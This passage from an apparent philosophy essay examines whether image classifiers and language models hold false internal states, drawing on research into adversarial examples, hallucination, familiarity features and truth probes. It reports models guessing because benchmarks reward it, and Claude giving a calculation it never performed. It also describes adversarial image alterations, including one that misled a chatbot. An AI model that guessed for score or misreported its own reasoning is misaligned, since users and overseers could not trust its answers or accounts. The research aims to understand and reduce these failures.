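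Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, raised a more awkward objection. He trained a network on unaltered pictures that were all mislabelled, and it still learned to label ordinary pictures correctly. He regards the original experiment as a special case of learning from errors. This might work because a dog that a network mistakes for a cat is probably rather catlike, so the wrong label is still informative about cats. If so, a network's mistakes contain information about the label it wrongly gave, whether or not anyone has altered the picture. This makes the altered pixels less special, but it does not show that they are unrelated to the class.

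Some alterations do seem to be unrelated to the class they make a network report. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for alterations that would fool one network but not ten others of the same design. These fooled the target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, against 52.1% for alterations made in the standard way. He then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with them, training a new network on altered pictures whose labels were shifted by a fixed rule, so that frogs were labelled "horse". The new network gave the correct label to only 2.5% of ordinary pictures and the label the rule would assign to 75.9%. It had learned to call frog-shaped things "horse". The alterations taught it nothing about horses, and apparently exploit a blind spot in one particular network.

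Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such cases exist, and had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated how common each kind is. They measured how much each successful alteration changed the outputs of four other networks, which differed from the target only in their random starting weights, and compared this change with the usual difference in output between pictures of the two classes. When attackers could move each pixel value by only one step out of 255, about 64% of the successful alterations produced less than a tenth of the usual difference. When they could move it by eight steps, only 0.2% did. Alterations that exploited blind spots were also easier to undo. When the researchers designed alterations not to affect other networks, then slightly cropped, rotated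 or recoloured the altered pictures, the target went back to the correct label about 86% of the time. With standard alterations, it kept the wrong label about 95% of the time.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question even the alterations that do carry over. They trained networks on pictures containing mainly the non-robust features, using methods that need no labels, such as filling in missing parts of a picture. They then measured how accurate a simple classifier was when it used what each network had learned, as a fraction of the accuracy reached after training on ordinary pictures. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, the fraction was 0.31 for non-robust features and 0.79 for robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training. This limits how useful the patterns are, but a pattern that helps only with labelling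 may still be a reliable sign of the label.

### Three descriptions of one mistake

We can describe the state that leads to "gibbon" in at least three ways, and each assumes that training gave the state a different function.

| Description | Function it assumes | Verdict on the altered panda | What it leads us to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state represents a gibbon | To correspond to gibbons | False | Other responses that depend on which animal is there go wrong to match |
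| The state represents a pattern that usually goes with gibbons | To correspond to that pattern | True, if the pattern is there | The alteration fools other networks and helps to teach them the class |
| The network fails, and no state is true or false | At most, to help produce the right label | Neither | Nothing further, unless we add an account of the causes |

The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues confirms the expectation in the second row, but it doesn't show that the network was right about something people can't see. If the pattern really is a sign of gibbons, then training kept the network's response to it because gibbons were there, which is what the first description requires. The dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* compares this to a brain state that responds to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and also to an impersonator. The impersonator does have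 the right hair and face. We still want to say that the state misrepresents who she is, and discovering exactly which features triggered it would not change our minds.

Choosing between the first two rows raises the same question that divides Millikan and Neander over the frog, which snaps at anything small, dark and moving. Training on ordinary photographs cannot settle it, because the pattern and the gibbon nearly always occurred together. Both descriptions might also be right, but about different states. An early layer could represent the pattern correctly, while a later state that also responds to long arms and a dark face misrepresents the animal. The later state would more plausibly be about gibbons, because gibbons are what those cues have in common. If the later layers responded only to the pattern, there would be little reason to prefer "gibbon".

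Blind spots are a clearer case of falsehood, even though they look more like glitches. If an alteration raises the state without adding anything that correlates with gibbons, the picture contains neither the animal nor the pattern. The state is then false whether its function is to correspond to the animal or to the pattern, like the signal in the injured frog that lunges at a hand. The only way to avoid this conclusion is to say that the state represents "a gibbon, or the pattern, or whatever else raises it", which brings back the disjunction problem.

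Radical enactivists can accept all these experimental results and redescribe them as they would the cow at night. Alterations that carry over from one network to another count only against the view that adversarial errors are random breakdowns. However, the first description, unlike the third, gives us reason to expect related mistakes elsewhere, though we can't look for them in a classifier that outputs only a single label.

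A chatbot that accepts images provides more evidence. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) gives an example in which an AI-generated picture of a woman was altered to make the list of numbers a network computes for it match the list for a picture of a man. Shown the original and the altered copy together, Claude Opus 4.6 described two people of different genders and declined to identify them as the same individual. Both responses are what we would expect if a state of the model falsely represented the altered picture as showing a man. However, this is a single conversation. The alteration also targeted everything the numbers encode about the picture, so it would be odd if only one response had changed.

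### Lens flares and birds' feathers

The philosopher Buckner thinks the debate has relied too much on a choice between signal and noise. The patterns aren't noise, because they help to label new pictures, but that doesn't make them features of the things in the pictures. Buckner proposes a third category, the artifact, for something that a method of processing introduces and that may still be useful for prediction.

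One of his examples is lens flare, the bright spots and streaks that appear when a camera points near a light. We can tell from a flare where the light is and how strong it is, but its shape depends as much on the lens as on the light, and nothing with that shape was in front of the camera. Another example is his own migraine aura, a jagged arc that spreads across the field of vision. The flickering light in a particular German forest reliably gave him one when he cycled through it on sunny days. He had these auras nowhere else in Germany, so an aura was a perfect sign that he was in that forest, though nobody would call it a feature of the forest.

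If non-robust features are like this, the second description is less appealing, because it implies that the classifier correctly detects something in the world that we miss. On Buckner's proposal, the state might instead correspond to something the network's own processing produces from the picture. The state would still be a sign of gibbons, as the aura was a sign of the forest. Later layers would make the mistake by treating it as a gibbon in a picture where something else had caused it, much as a viewer might take a lens flare in a science-fiction film for a ray gun.

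Buckner does not claim that the patterns are artifacts, and he warns against assuming so just because people can't see them. Many birds have an extra kind of colour-detecting cell, and they may see striking contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that many differences between what networks and people represent are adaptations to different data, bodies and goals, not errors on the way to a single best picture of the world. This is a good reason not to call a network wrong merely for using an unfamiliar pattern, but the label "gibbon" is still wrong by the standard of the classifier's own task, which is to match labels.

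What counts as an artifact also depends on what we want the image for. The director J.J. Abrams wanted the hundreds of lens flares in his first *Star Trek* film, so Buckner thinks they are not artifacts there. This dependence on purpose is a drawback if we hoped to use the category to work out what the network's state is about, because it raises again the problem of the farmer and her neighbour, who use the same classifier for different purposes.

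Buckner suggests three ways to make progress. Researchers could find out which design choices produce which patterns, as they have for the checkerboard marks that some image-generating networks leave. They could look for the same pattern using very different methods, since an artifact of one method is unlikely to turn up in the others. Or they could test whether changing the thing they have detected changes anything else in the world, since changing an artifact would not.

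The evidence on the second test is mixed. Ilyas and colleagues found that non-robust features carry over between networks of different designs, but work by Li and colleagues suggests that they mostly do not carry over between networks trained in different ways. The third test seems too demanding for our purpose. Smoke is real and indicates fire, even though blowing it away does not put the fire out. Buckner himself allows that some sciences may have to do without the third test.

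### What people see in adversarial images

People can sometimes tell how a network has labelled an adversarial image. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people strange patterns that a network had labelled with high confidence as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel", and asked which of two labels the network had given. People picked the right one 74% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They also did better than chance with altered handwritten digits and with objects whose surface texture had led a network to misclassify them.

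The agreement is real but rather shallow. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the results and found that when people chose from 48 labels, they agreed with the network on only about 10% of images, compared with 2% by guessing. In one of their new experiments, people saw a fluorescent orange curve that a network had labelled "volcano" and chose between volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp, all of which might have a glowing orange curve. With similar options like these, agreement was 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% when the other options were random. People were apparently guessing from colours and simple shapes, while the network assigned more than 99% confidence to its answer.

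None of these pictures was much like the famous panda image. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in it, perhaps simply because human eyes are not sharp enough. They add that a small rotation usually undoes this kind of alteration. In the tests by Crawford and colleagues, such fragility was typical of blind spots, so the panda image may not contain a gibbon pattern.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested alterations nearly as slight. They showed people two altered copies of one photograph, for as long as they liked, and asked, for example, which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. In one experiment, they altered the two copies towards different classes. Even when no pixel value had moved by more than two steps out of 255, people chose the copy altered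 towards the class in question on 52% of trials. The effect was tiny, but with hundreds of participants it was clearly not chance. The preferred copy changed with the question, so people were not just picking the sharper or noisier picture. A network not used to make the alterations chose the same way 85.3% of the time.

Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to fine statistical regularities in natural images. This favours the idea that some alterations contain a real pattern, since people did not learn to see from the network's training set. But people asked only to name the object in an altered picture rarely got it wrong, even when the changes were much larger. Human vision seems to register the pattern but give it very little weight, whereas the pattern determines the network's label.

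These errors are somewhat like perceptual illusions, because others can share them. If a woman sees ten steps when there are twelve, other people would make the same mistake, and if an alteration carries over to other networks, they will also classify the altered panda image as a gibbon. But once the woman has counted the steps, she knows there are twelve, even if she still seems to see ten. She then has one state that is right and another that is wrong, whereas an ordinary classifier has only a single classification.

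Zhou and Firestone instead compare these images to a cloud that looks like a dog without looking as though it *is* a dog. People can draw this distinction, but a classifier has to choose a label from its list and cannot indicate that the resemblance is only superficial. So perhaps "bagel" means only "more like a bagel than like anything else on the list", which may well be true of the golden blob. The equivalent claim is much less plausible for the panda labelled "gibbon", since the image still looks far more like a panda. Saying that it looks like a gibbon *to the network* seems to mean only that the network labels it "gibbon".

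### Training that separates the pattern from the animal

If ordinary photographs cannot decide between "gibbon" and "pattern that goes with gibbons", it would help to train the network on pictures in which the two come apart. Adversarial training does this. For each picture, a program looks for the small alteration that raises the network's error most, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered picture. The aim is to find weights θ that minimise

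> E[max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)].

The label y stays the same, so an altered panda is still labelled "panda" however much of a gibbon pattern it contains. On the functional account, this changes what the network's states are supposed to correspond to. Each time the network responds to the pattern alone, training corrects it, just as a cow labelled "cow" weakened the connection between h and "horse". The responses that remain are there because they correlated with the animal even where the pattern did not.

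There is some evidence that such training also makes networks more like people. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), which used recordings of human brain responses to natural scenes, reports brain-like coding in models with added robustness but not in standard ones. The reverse also seems to be true. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* finds that networks become harder to fool when they are also trained to match activity in human visual areas, especially the later ones.

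A more recent result is less encouraging. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested four robust networks on artificial pictures designed to make pairs of the networks disagree, and asked 60 people what the pictures showed. People agreed with one another, but none of the networks agreed with them more often than chance. Pictures designed this way are a severe test, and the same networks might agree with people about most photographs. But the result suggests that adversarial training removes only some of the patterns that people don't use, so a robust network's state for gibbons could still be about one of the patterns that remain.

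Using one state for several tasks might narrow the choice further. Patterns that help only with labelling would be little use to a network that also had to fill in missing parts of a picture or judge how far away the animal was. Veerabadran and colleagues cite evidence that training on several tasks at once makes a network harder to fool on each of them. A state shaped by such training would more plausibly be about the animal, since the animal is what the tasks have in common.

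Some of this indeterminacy will probably remain, because no training can separate a gibbon from everything that might occur with it, but it does not always matter. Suppose an adversarially trained network still labels a slightly altered panda "gibbon", although its training has repeatedly corrected such responses to match the animal shown. It would then be hard to maintain that the network's state is true because it is only about the pattern, and someone who thinks function determines content could fairly call it false.

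## What is false when a language model hallucinates

An image classifier has to choose a label from its list even when none of them fits, whereas a language model can write "I don't know", though it often writes something else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

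If a language model writes "Adam Kalai was born on 3 July", the sentence is false. It is harder to say whether anything inside the model is also false, partly because people use "hallucination" for events that have little in common.

### One word for several events

At least four different things can lie behind a false answer.

- The model lacks the fact and guesses, as it seems to have done with the birthday.
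- The model's activations contain the right answer, but the output is wrong.
- The model has learned a falsehood and repeats it.
- The model is continuing a fiction, or going along with a false premise in the question.

Researchers also measure hallucinations against different standards.

| Standard | What the output has to agree with | Can a true statement be a hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | The facts | No |
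| Faithfulness | The prompt, or a document supplied with it | Yes |
| Training text | The documents the model learned from | Yes |
| Warrant | What reliable sources would support | Yes, if it is true by luck |

The first two standards come from surveys such as *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025). If an article reports that the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary that reports a rejection is unfaithful, even if the article is wrong. *Innovation* (2026) describes a mathematical framework that uses the third standard, under which a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia. That includes a correct guess at a birthday Wikipedia doesn't list, but not a mistake copied from Wikipedia. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025)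 uses the fourth, which counts as a hallucination any claim a reader takes the output to make that a well-informed person could not conclude from reliable sources.

Whether a language model must hallucinate can depend on which outputs count as correct, and this choice is easy to miss. Cossio reports a proof that every language model must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues deny this, and describe a program that looks up answers to a fixed set of questions, does simple arithmetic, and otherwise replies "I don't know". The two claims are compatible because the proof allows exactly one right output for each input and does not count declining to answer as correct.

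All four standards apply to outputs, and none of them gives an internal state a correctness condition. To find one, we have to look at how each kind of false answer arises.

### Why prediction produces errors about rare facts

Suppose a sentence begins "Her birthday is", and no training text gives this woman's birthday. The best a pre-trained model can do is give each date a probability of about 1/365, for an average penalty of ln 365, or 5.90. If it put 0.9 on an arbitrary date and split the rest evenly among the others, its average penalty would be about 8.18, so training favours the even spread. But the model still has to write something, and if it samples a date from these even probabilities, the date will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

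It is very hard to find anything false inside the model in this case. Its probabilities were as good as the evidence allowed, and someone who gives each of 365 raffle tickets the same chance of winning is not mistaken when ticket 184 wins. The falsehood appeared only when the model had to give a single date.

Kalai and colleagues prove that rare facts set a minimum error rate for pre-trained models, even if the training text contains no errors. The minimum depends on how many facts appear in the text exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds in a forest, and 200 of them belong to species she has seen only once. She should expect about one in five of the next birds to belong to a species she has never seen. Similarly, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about a fifth of the birthdays that come up later will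 be ones the model has never met. The theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

> error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of the N training examples whose fact appears exactly once, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, is the model's calibration error, meaning how far its probabilities differ overall from the frequencies in the text. If N is 100 million, s is 0.2 and the model is perfectly calibrated, it must be wrong at least 18% of the time.

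A more general theorem relates a model's errors in writing to its errors in judging whether statements are valid. The model judges a mixture of valid statements and an equal number of random errors, and it counts as accepting a statement if it gives the statement more than a certain probability. The error rate in what the model writes is at least about twice the rate at which it misjudges the mixture. Models rarely misspell words, because spelling has patterns that separate right from wrong, but no such pattern links a person's name to her birthday.

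A model can avoid these errors by giving up calibration, for example by replying "I don't know" to everything. Later training pushes models somewhat in this direction, so we also need to explain why they still guess.

### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday is then worth 1/365 of a point more than admitting ignorance. The published version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proposes that the question itself should state how much a wrong answer costs. If a wrong answer costs L points and the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score of a guess is

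> p − (1 − p) × L.

This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). If a wrong answer loses 3 points, for example, answering is worthwhile only if the answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Lose 1 | Lose 3 | Lose 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
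| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model scores higher if only right answers count. If each wrong answer subtracted a point, the older model would score −51 on a hundred questions and the newer one −4.

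Developers use such scores to decide which models and training methods to keep, which favors guessing. A wrong guess is therefore less likely to reveal a false internal state. A student who guesses "1815" on an exam because a blank earns nothing is, in a sense, doing what the exam rewards, and if the answer is wrong, she has written something false without believing it.

But a student who knew the scoring rules would leave the question blank if a wrong answer lost enough points. Kalai and colleagues told four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, how their answers would be scored. They report that all four scored below zero when each mistake lost the equivalent of 3 or 9 points, so the models would have done better to answer nothing. Either the models had no accurate estimate of their chances of being right, or they had one and did not use it to decide whether to answer. Research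 on the internal workings of models offers some support for the first explanation.

### States that mark a name as familiar

Interpretability researchers call a pattern in a model's activations a "feature" if they can identify and describe it, often by what activates it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports which features determine whether the model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about a person.

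1. One group of features is active by default and leads the model to reply that it doesn't have enough information.
2. When the question names somebody the model has learned a lot about, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features become active and suppress the first group. The model then answers.
3. When the question names an unknown person, such as "Michael Batkin", nothing suppresses the first group, and the model declines to answer.

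The researchers then activated the "known answer" features by hand while the model processed a question about Batkin. The model quite consistently wrote that he plays chess.

The refusal can also fail without outside intervention. Claude may recognise a name but have no other information about the person. The features for known names may still become active and switch off the refusal, and the model then makes something up.

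Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar states in Google's small Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if a model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They looked for features that were active for one group and not the other. One feature became active for "Michael Joordan" and the film *20 Angry Men*, and another for "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*. The first feature was also active more often for songs released after the models' training ended.

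Increasing the "unknown" feature made the smallest model refuse almost every question, including one about a famous basketball player. Increasing the "known" feature made it invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player, where it had previously declined to answer. Overall, however, increasing the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly.

They also found part of the mechanism. When the model answers a question about a player, some components in the later layers attend to the player's name and copy facts from there to the place where the answer forms. Increasing the "unknown" feature makes these components attend less to the name, and increasing the "known" feature makes them attend more, even when the player is invented and there are no facts to copy.

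### Whether a familiarity state can be false

A familiarity state that becomes active for someone the model knows nothing about seems to be a good candidate for a false internal state. An enactivist would probably reply that the state is only a switch, and that the "unknown" feature is an instruction to refuse rather than a report that could be false.

In the main experiment with Gemma, the model guessed at some of 100 questions about unknown items, and increasing the "unknown" feature stopped nearly all of the guesses. This is close to the correction test, but it does not settle the question, because an instruction to refuse would have had the same effect.

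Other results fit the switch interpretation less well. The feature affects how much later components attend to a name as well as whether the model refuses. It also slightly changes the model's answer when asked if it is sure it knows a player or film. These effects have little in common except that they all suit an unfamiliar name, like the effects of the signal that controls a car's headlights, dashboard and sunshade. More importantly, the researchers extracted these features from the version of Gemma that had only been pre-trained. Training to refuse came later and apparently put an existing state to a new use. So the state can't have begun as an instruction to refuse, although it might have become one.

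Even if the state has a correctness condition, there are two obvious candidates for it. The "known" feature might indicate that the name is familiar, or that the model has facts about the name's owner. When Claude recognises a name and knows nothing else, the state is true on the first reading and false on the second. The dispute about the frog has the same structure. Neander's approach favours the familiar name, because that is what the earlier layers can detect. Millikan's favours the available facts, because the later layers work properly only if there are facts to find. The second reading seems better for a model trained in when to refuse. That training rewarded the state's influence on refusals where it stopped the model from making things up, and a familiar name is not enough to prevent that.

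So a misfiring familiarity state is probably a misrepresentation if the functional account is right, and few other states behind hallucinations have been studied as much in experiments. But the state misrepresents what information the model has, while the false sentence is about Batkin. Nothing in these experiments suggests that the model represented him as a chess player before it had to write something about him.

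Šekrst (2026) writes in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* that AI hallucinations do not so far correspond to any underlying mental state or experience. That may well be right about experience, but at least some hallucinations come from an internal state that seems to have gone wrong.

### Wrong answers despite the right information

A guess can look the same as a mistake by a model that has the right information. One way to tell them apart is to ask the same question several times. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers as a sign that the model has no stable belief. DeepSeek, for example, gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday. If some internal state had represented Kalai as born on 3 July, it is hard to see why the model would have given two other dates.

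In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) questioned models repeatedly to find out which facts the models reliably got right. They then asked about those facts again after misleading material, such as other questions with wrong answers, and the models sometimes answered wrongly. Probes could often distinguish these mistakes from those due to ignorance, so the two kinds differ inside the model as well as in how they arise. However, a model given several wrong answers may simply be continuing the pattern, in which case its own wrong answer isn't much of a failure.

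Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* by studying mistakes that models make on ordinary questions. They collected many answers to each question and trained a probe to pick the one most likely to be right. Sometimes the probe picked the right answer even though the model usually gave a wrong one. In Laubrock's experiments, too, probes could distinguish true statements from false ones in models that answered badly.

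In these cases the output is false, but it would be odd to attribute the error to a false internal state about the fact. The model is more like a traveller who has an accurate map of Toronto but holds it upside down. Probe results can be misleading here, because a probe may derive an answer from information that the rest of the model never uses.

The evidence that a model has information about its own likely mistakes is weaker. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in Gemma that, when a wrong answer is compared with a right one, is more active before the wrong answer about 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to phrases such as "reasons unknown" and "not disclosed". This is some evidence that the model has a state about missing information and sometimes answers despite it.

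### The dispute over probes for truth

If a model had a state that marked sentences as true or false, we could use it to tell the different events apart. For example, we could check whether a model that wrote "Sydney is the capital of Australia" had marked the sentence as true or false. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained probes on true and false statements about subjects such as cities and animals, and the probes did well on subjects that were not in their training data.

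Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that such probes, when trained on affirmative statements, do poorly on the negations of those statements. A probe that has learned to recognise that "Paris is in France" is true should also recognise that "Paris is not in France" is false. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had learned something that correlates with truth in the training examples but isn't truth.

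They were equally doubtful about a method that needs no labels. It looks for a quantity whose values for a statement and its negation add up to 1, as probabilities do. But negating a statement also flips other properties. If most people believe that goldfish forget everything in three seconds, most people do not believe the negation. A probe for common belief would therefore pass the test but classify the false claim about goldfish as true.

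Levinstein and Herrmann regard whether language models have beliefs as a largely empirical question, and do not conclude that the models have none. They too reject the argument that a system trained to predict text can't track the truth.

Later work has answered part of their objection. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found two directions in the activations of several models. Along the first, true statements differ from false ones in the same way whether or not they contain a "not", but along the second the difference reverses when the statement is negative. A probe trained only on affirmative statements picks up a mixture of the two, which explains why it fails on negations. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, shifted activations along a direction found in this way, which led models to treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

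This is fairly good evidence that some models have a state that correlates with truth, at least for simple statements, and that they use it. It is much less clear that the same state exists for every subject. Orgad and colleagues found that probes for correct answers often fail when moved from one kind of task to another. These results also don't separate truth from common belief, because the two agree about nearly all simple statements. Separating them requires testing common misconceptions, but if a probe read "true" for a misconception, that would show only that the model is either wrong about the facts or right about what people believe.

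### Learned falsehoods and false premises

A model is most likely to have a false state about the world when it has learned a falsehood and gives it consistently. The forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that, in Arabic, this small model confidently puts the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Manipulating the model's familiarity features affected this wrong answer just as it affects right ones. So the model seems to have learned a wrong answer rather than mistaken an unfamiliar name for a familiar one.

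This case is easier than the goldfish sentence. Arabic writers presumably also put the Eiffel Tower in Paris, so the answer is wrong about both the world and the text. A defender of functions could therefore call a state that links the tower to Dubai false without deciding which of the two it is about.

There may be no such state. The model may just have a tendency to complete Arabic sentences about tall towers with "Dubai". Further questions would help distinguish these possibilities. If the model's answers also placed the tower on the Persian Gulf and gave dirhams as the currency visitors need, one false state about the tower's location would explain all of the answers, whereas the tendency would explain only "Dubai".

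Fictions and false premises are at the other extreme. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that says Aristotle learned about the motion of the planets from Galileo and asks how this influenced his philosophy. A model may write a fluent essay in response, although Galileo was born nearly two thousand years after Aristotle. The same model often gives the right dates when asked directly when each man lived. Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that the model writes the essay because it lacks the structure of time that human understanding has. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for an essay that takes the premise for granted, which a novelist could also write without having any false beliefs about Aristotle.

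Ackermann and Emanuilov add that a language model cannot abstain, because its design forces it to produce another word. The model does have to write something, but it can abstain by writing "I don't know", and in Claude the features that lead to that answer are active by default.

Playing a role can have the same effect as a false premise. A note in Anthropic's research series Transformer Circuits Thread explains that pre-training teaches a model about many kinds of character, and that later training makes one of them, the helpful assistant, the default. In one experiment, Claude was told to be a preschool student instead. If a model playing that role gets a hard question wrong, it may be doing what it was instructed to do.

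### Indifference, missing propositions and good prediction

Some philosophers think one account covers all of these events. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, borrow Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a liar, who cares what the truth is because he wants to hide it, and a bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true. They call bullshit "soft" if it merely shows no concern for truth, and "hard" if the speaker also wants to mislead people about his aims. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. They also dislike the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the model tried to perceive the world and failed.

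This reading fits the guesses quite well, and it fits some cases of invented working even better. Anthropic reports that when researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate, it gave an answer and described a calculation, but the researchers found no sign that it had done one. The same model does calculate easier square roots in the way it describes.

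Indifference to truth has two problems as a general account of hallucination. First, a system that is indifferent to truth is also indifferent when it writes something true, so indifference does not explain what is special about the errors. Second, one would not expect a bullshitter to refuse by default, as Claude does. Whether the model answers depends partly on whether it has the information, even if it sometimes gets this wrong. Hicks and his colleagues could reply that the refusal is also just text that training rewarded, though one could similarly say that a cautious employee's refusals are just behavior that was rewarded.

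Mácha (2026), in *Language Without Propositions*, thinks the comparison with bullshit gives language models too much credit. A bullshitter understands the standard of truth he ignores and could tell the truth if he wanted to. A language model, in Mácha's view, has nothing inside it that could be true or false, because it represents words and parts of words, while truth belongs to propositions, such as that Paris is the capital of France. He distinguishes this problem from the lack of a reliable source of truths, arguing that models would still make things up if every sentence in their training text were true. As a remedy, he proposes building simple propositions into the vectors a model starts with.

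If Mácha is right, no hallucination involves a false internal state. His thesis fits the birthday guesses best, since nothing in the model seems to correspond to the proposition that Kalai was born on 3 July, but it fits other cases less well. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found features for Texas between the question and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the answer became "Sacramento". An intermediate state that the model combines with a further fact in this way plays much of the role that a proposition plays in reasoning. Mácha could reply that it only represents Texas and that nothing in the model asserts anything about Dallas, but he would then need to explain what asserting would add.

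The lack of propositions probably doesn't explain why models make things up, either. The theorem about rare facts applies to any system that matches the frequencies in its training text, however it stores what it has learned. A model with a perfect list of true propositions would still have to guess at a birthday missing from the list, or say that it didn't know. Propositions might make it easier to check whether the list contains an answer, which is a real advantage. But the familiarity features seem to perform a crude version of this check without such a list.

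On a third reading, the model is doing well at the task it was trained on, which is predicting text. This reading clearly fits the even spread over 365 dates, and it also fits popular misconceptions and many essays on false premises. It does not fit placing the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, which is a bad prediction. It also does not fit a model that was later rewarded in training for refusing when it lacked an answer, because by that standard a confident guess is a failure.

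### What a rate of wrong guesses leaves out

Models differ widely in how often they guess when they don't have the right answer. One way to measure this is to divide the number of wrong answers by the total number of wrong answers and declined questions. For the two models that OpenAI compared on SimpleQA, this gives 99% (75/76) for o4-mini and 33% (26/78) for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini answered almost the same number of questions correctly and differed mostly in how often they declined to answer. o4-mini's higher error rate therefore does not show that it has many more false internal states. A developer could reduce that rate to zero by making the model decline every question, without changing any of its internal states about the facts.

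The rate also combines guesses, learned falsehoods and mistakes by models that had the right information. Kalai and colleagues had models answer each question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed, which reduced wrong answers in all four models they tested. This method should remove many birthday guesses, which vary between attempts, but it would not remove a stable falsehood, such as the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Dubai. So if a model's rate fell a long way, stable falsehoods might make up a larger share of its remaining errors. To learn anything about content from o4-mini's 99%, a researcher would have to sort the guesses by asking each question again in different words, checking whether a familiarity state had been active, and correcting that state to see whether the model then declined.

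## Whether an error must be detectable by the system that makes it

When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for one man's birthday, anyone who compared the answers could tell that at least two were wrong, but nothing suggests that the model could detect this. Some philosophers hold that a state has content for a system only if the system itself could register that the state is wrong. This is a stronger condition than the misrepresentation requirement, which is only that error be possible. An ordinary image classifier seems to fail the stronger condition, since it does not detect which of its labels are wrong.

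### An error for the frog

Mark Bickhard objects that teleosemantic theories leave a frog unable to discover its own errors. When a frog snaps at a pebble, these theories count its signal as false because of what such signals did for its ancestors. To discover the error, the frog would have to know that history and compare it with the pebble, which no frog can do. Bickhard therefore argues in *Interaction and Representation* that, on these theories, the error exists only for an observer.

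He makes the same complaint about Fodor's idea that a state means "horse" if other things cause it only because horses do, and not the reverse. A poison can trigger a receptor on a cell only because the receptor responds to a natural messenger molecule, and the messenger's effect does not depend on the poison's. This meets Fodor's condition, but the cell hasn't mistaken the poison for anything.

Bickhard thinks that a state can be right or wrong *for* a system only if the system could, at least potentially, detect the difference. He adds that a system with no way to detect its errors could not learn from them.

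His own theory gives the frog another way to be wrong. On this theory, the frog represents a chance to eat rather than a fly. When a fly passes, the frog's visual processing sets up an indication that it could flick its tongue and eat, along with an internal state that it should reach if it does. The frog needs such indications to choose between actions, since it will probably jump into the water instead if it also sees the shadow of a hawk. The indication's truth condition is that the surroundings have the properties needed for the flick to end as indicated, although nothing in the frog describes those properties. If the frog flicks its tongue and does not reach the expected state, the indication was false, and this failure is an event inside the frog that can affect what it does next. The frog needs no further representation to detect the failure, so there is no regress.

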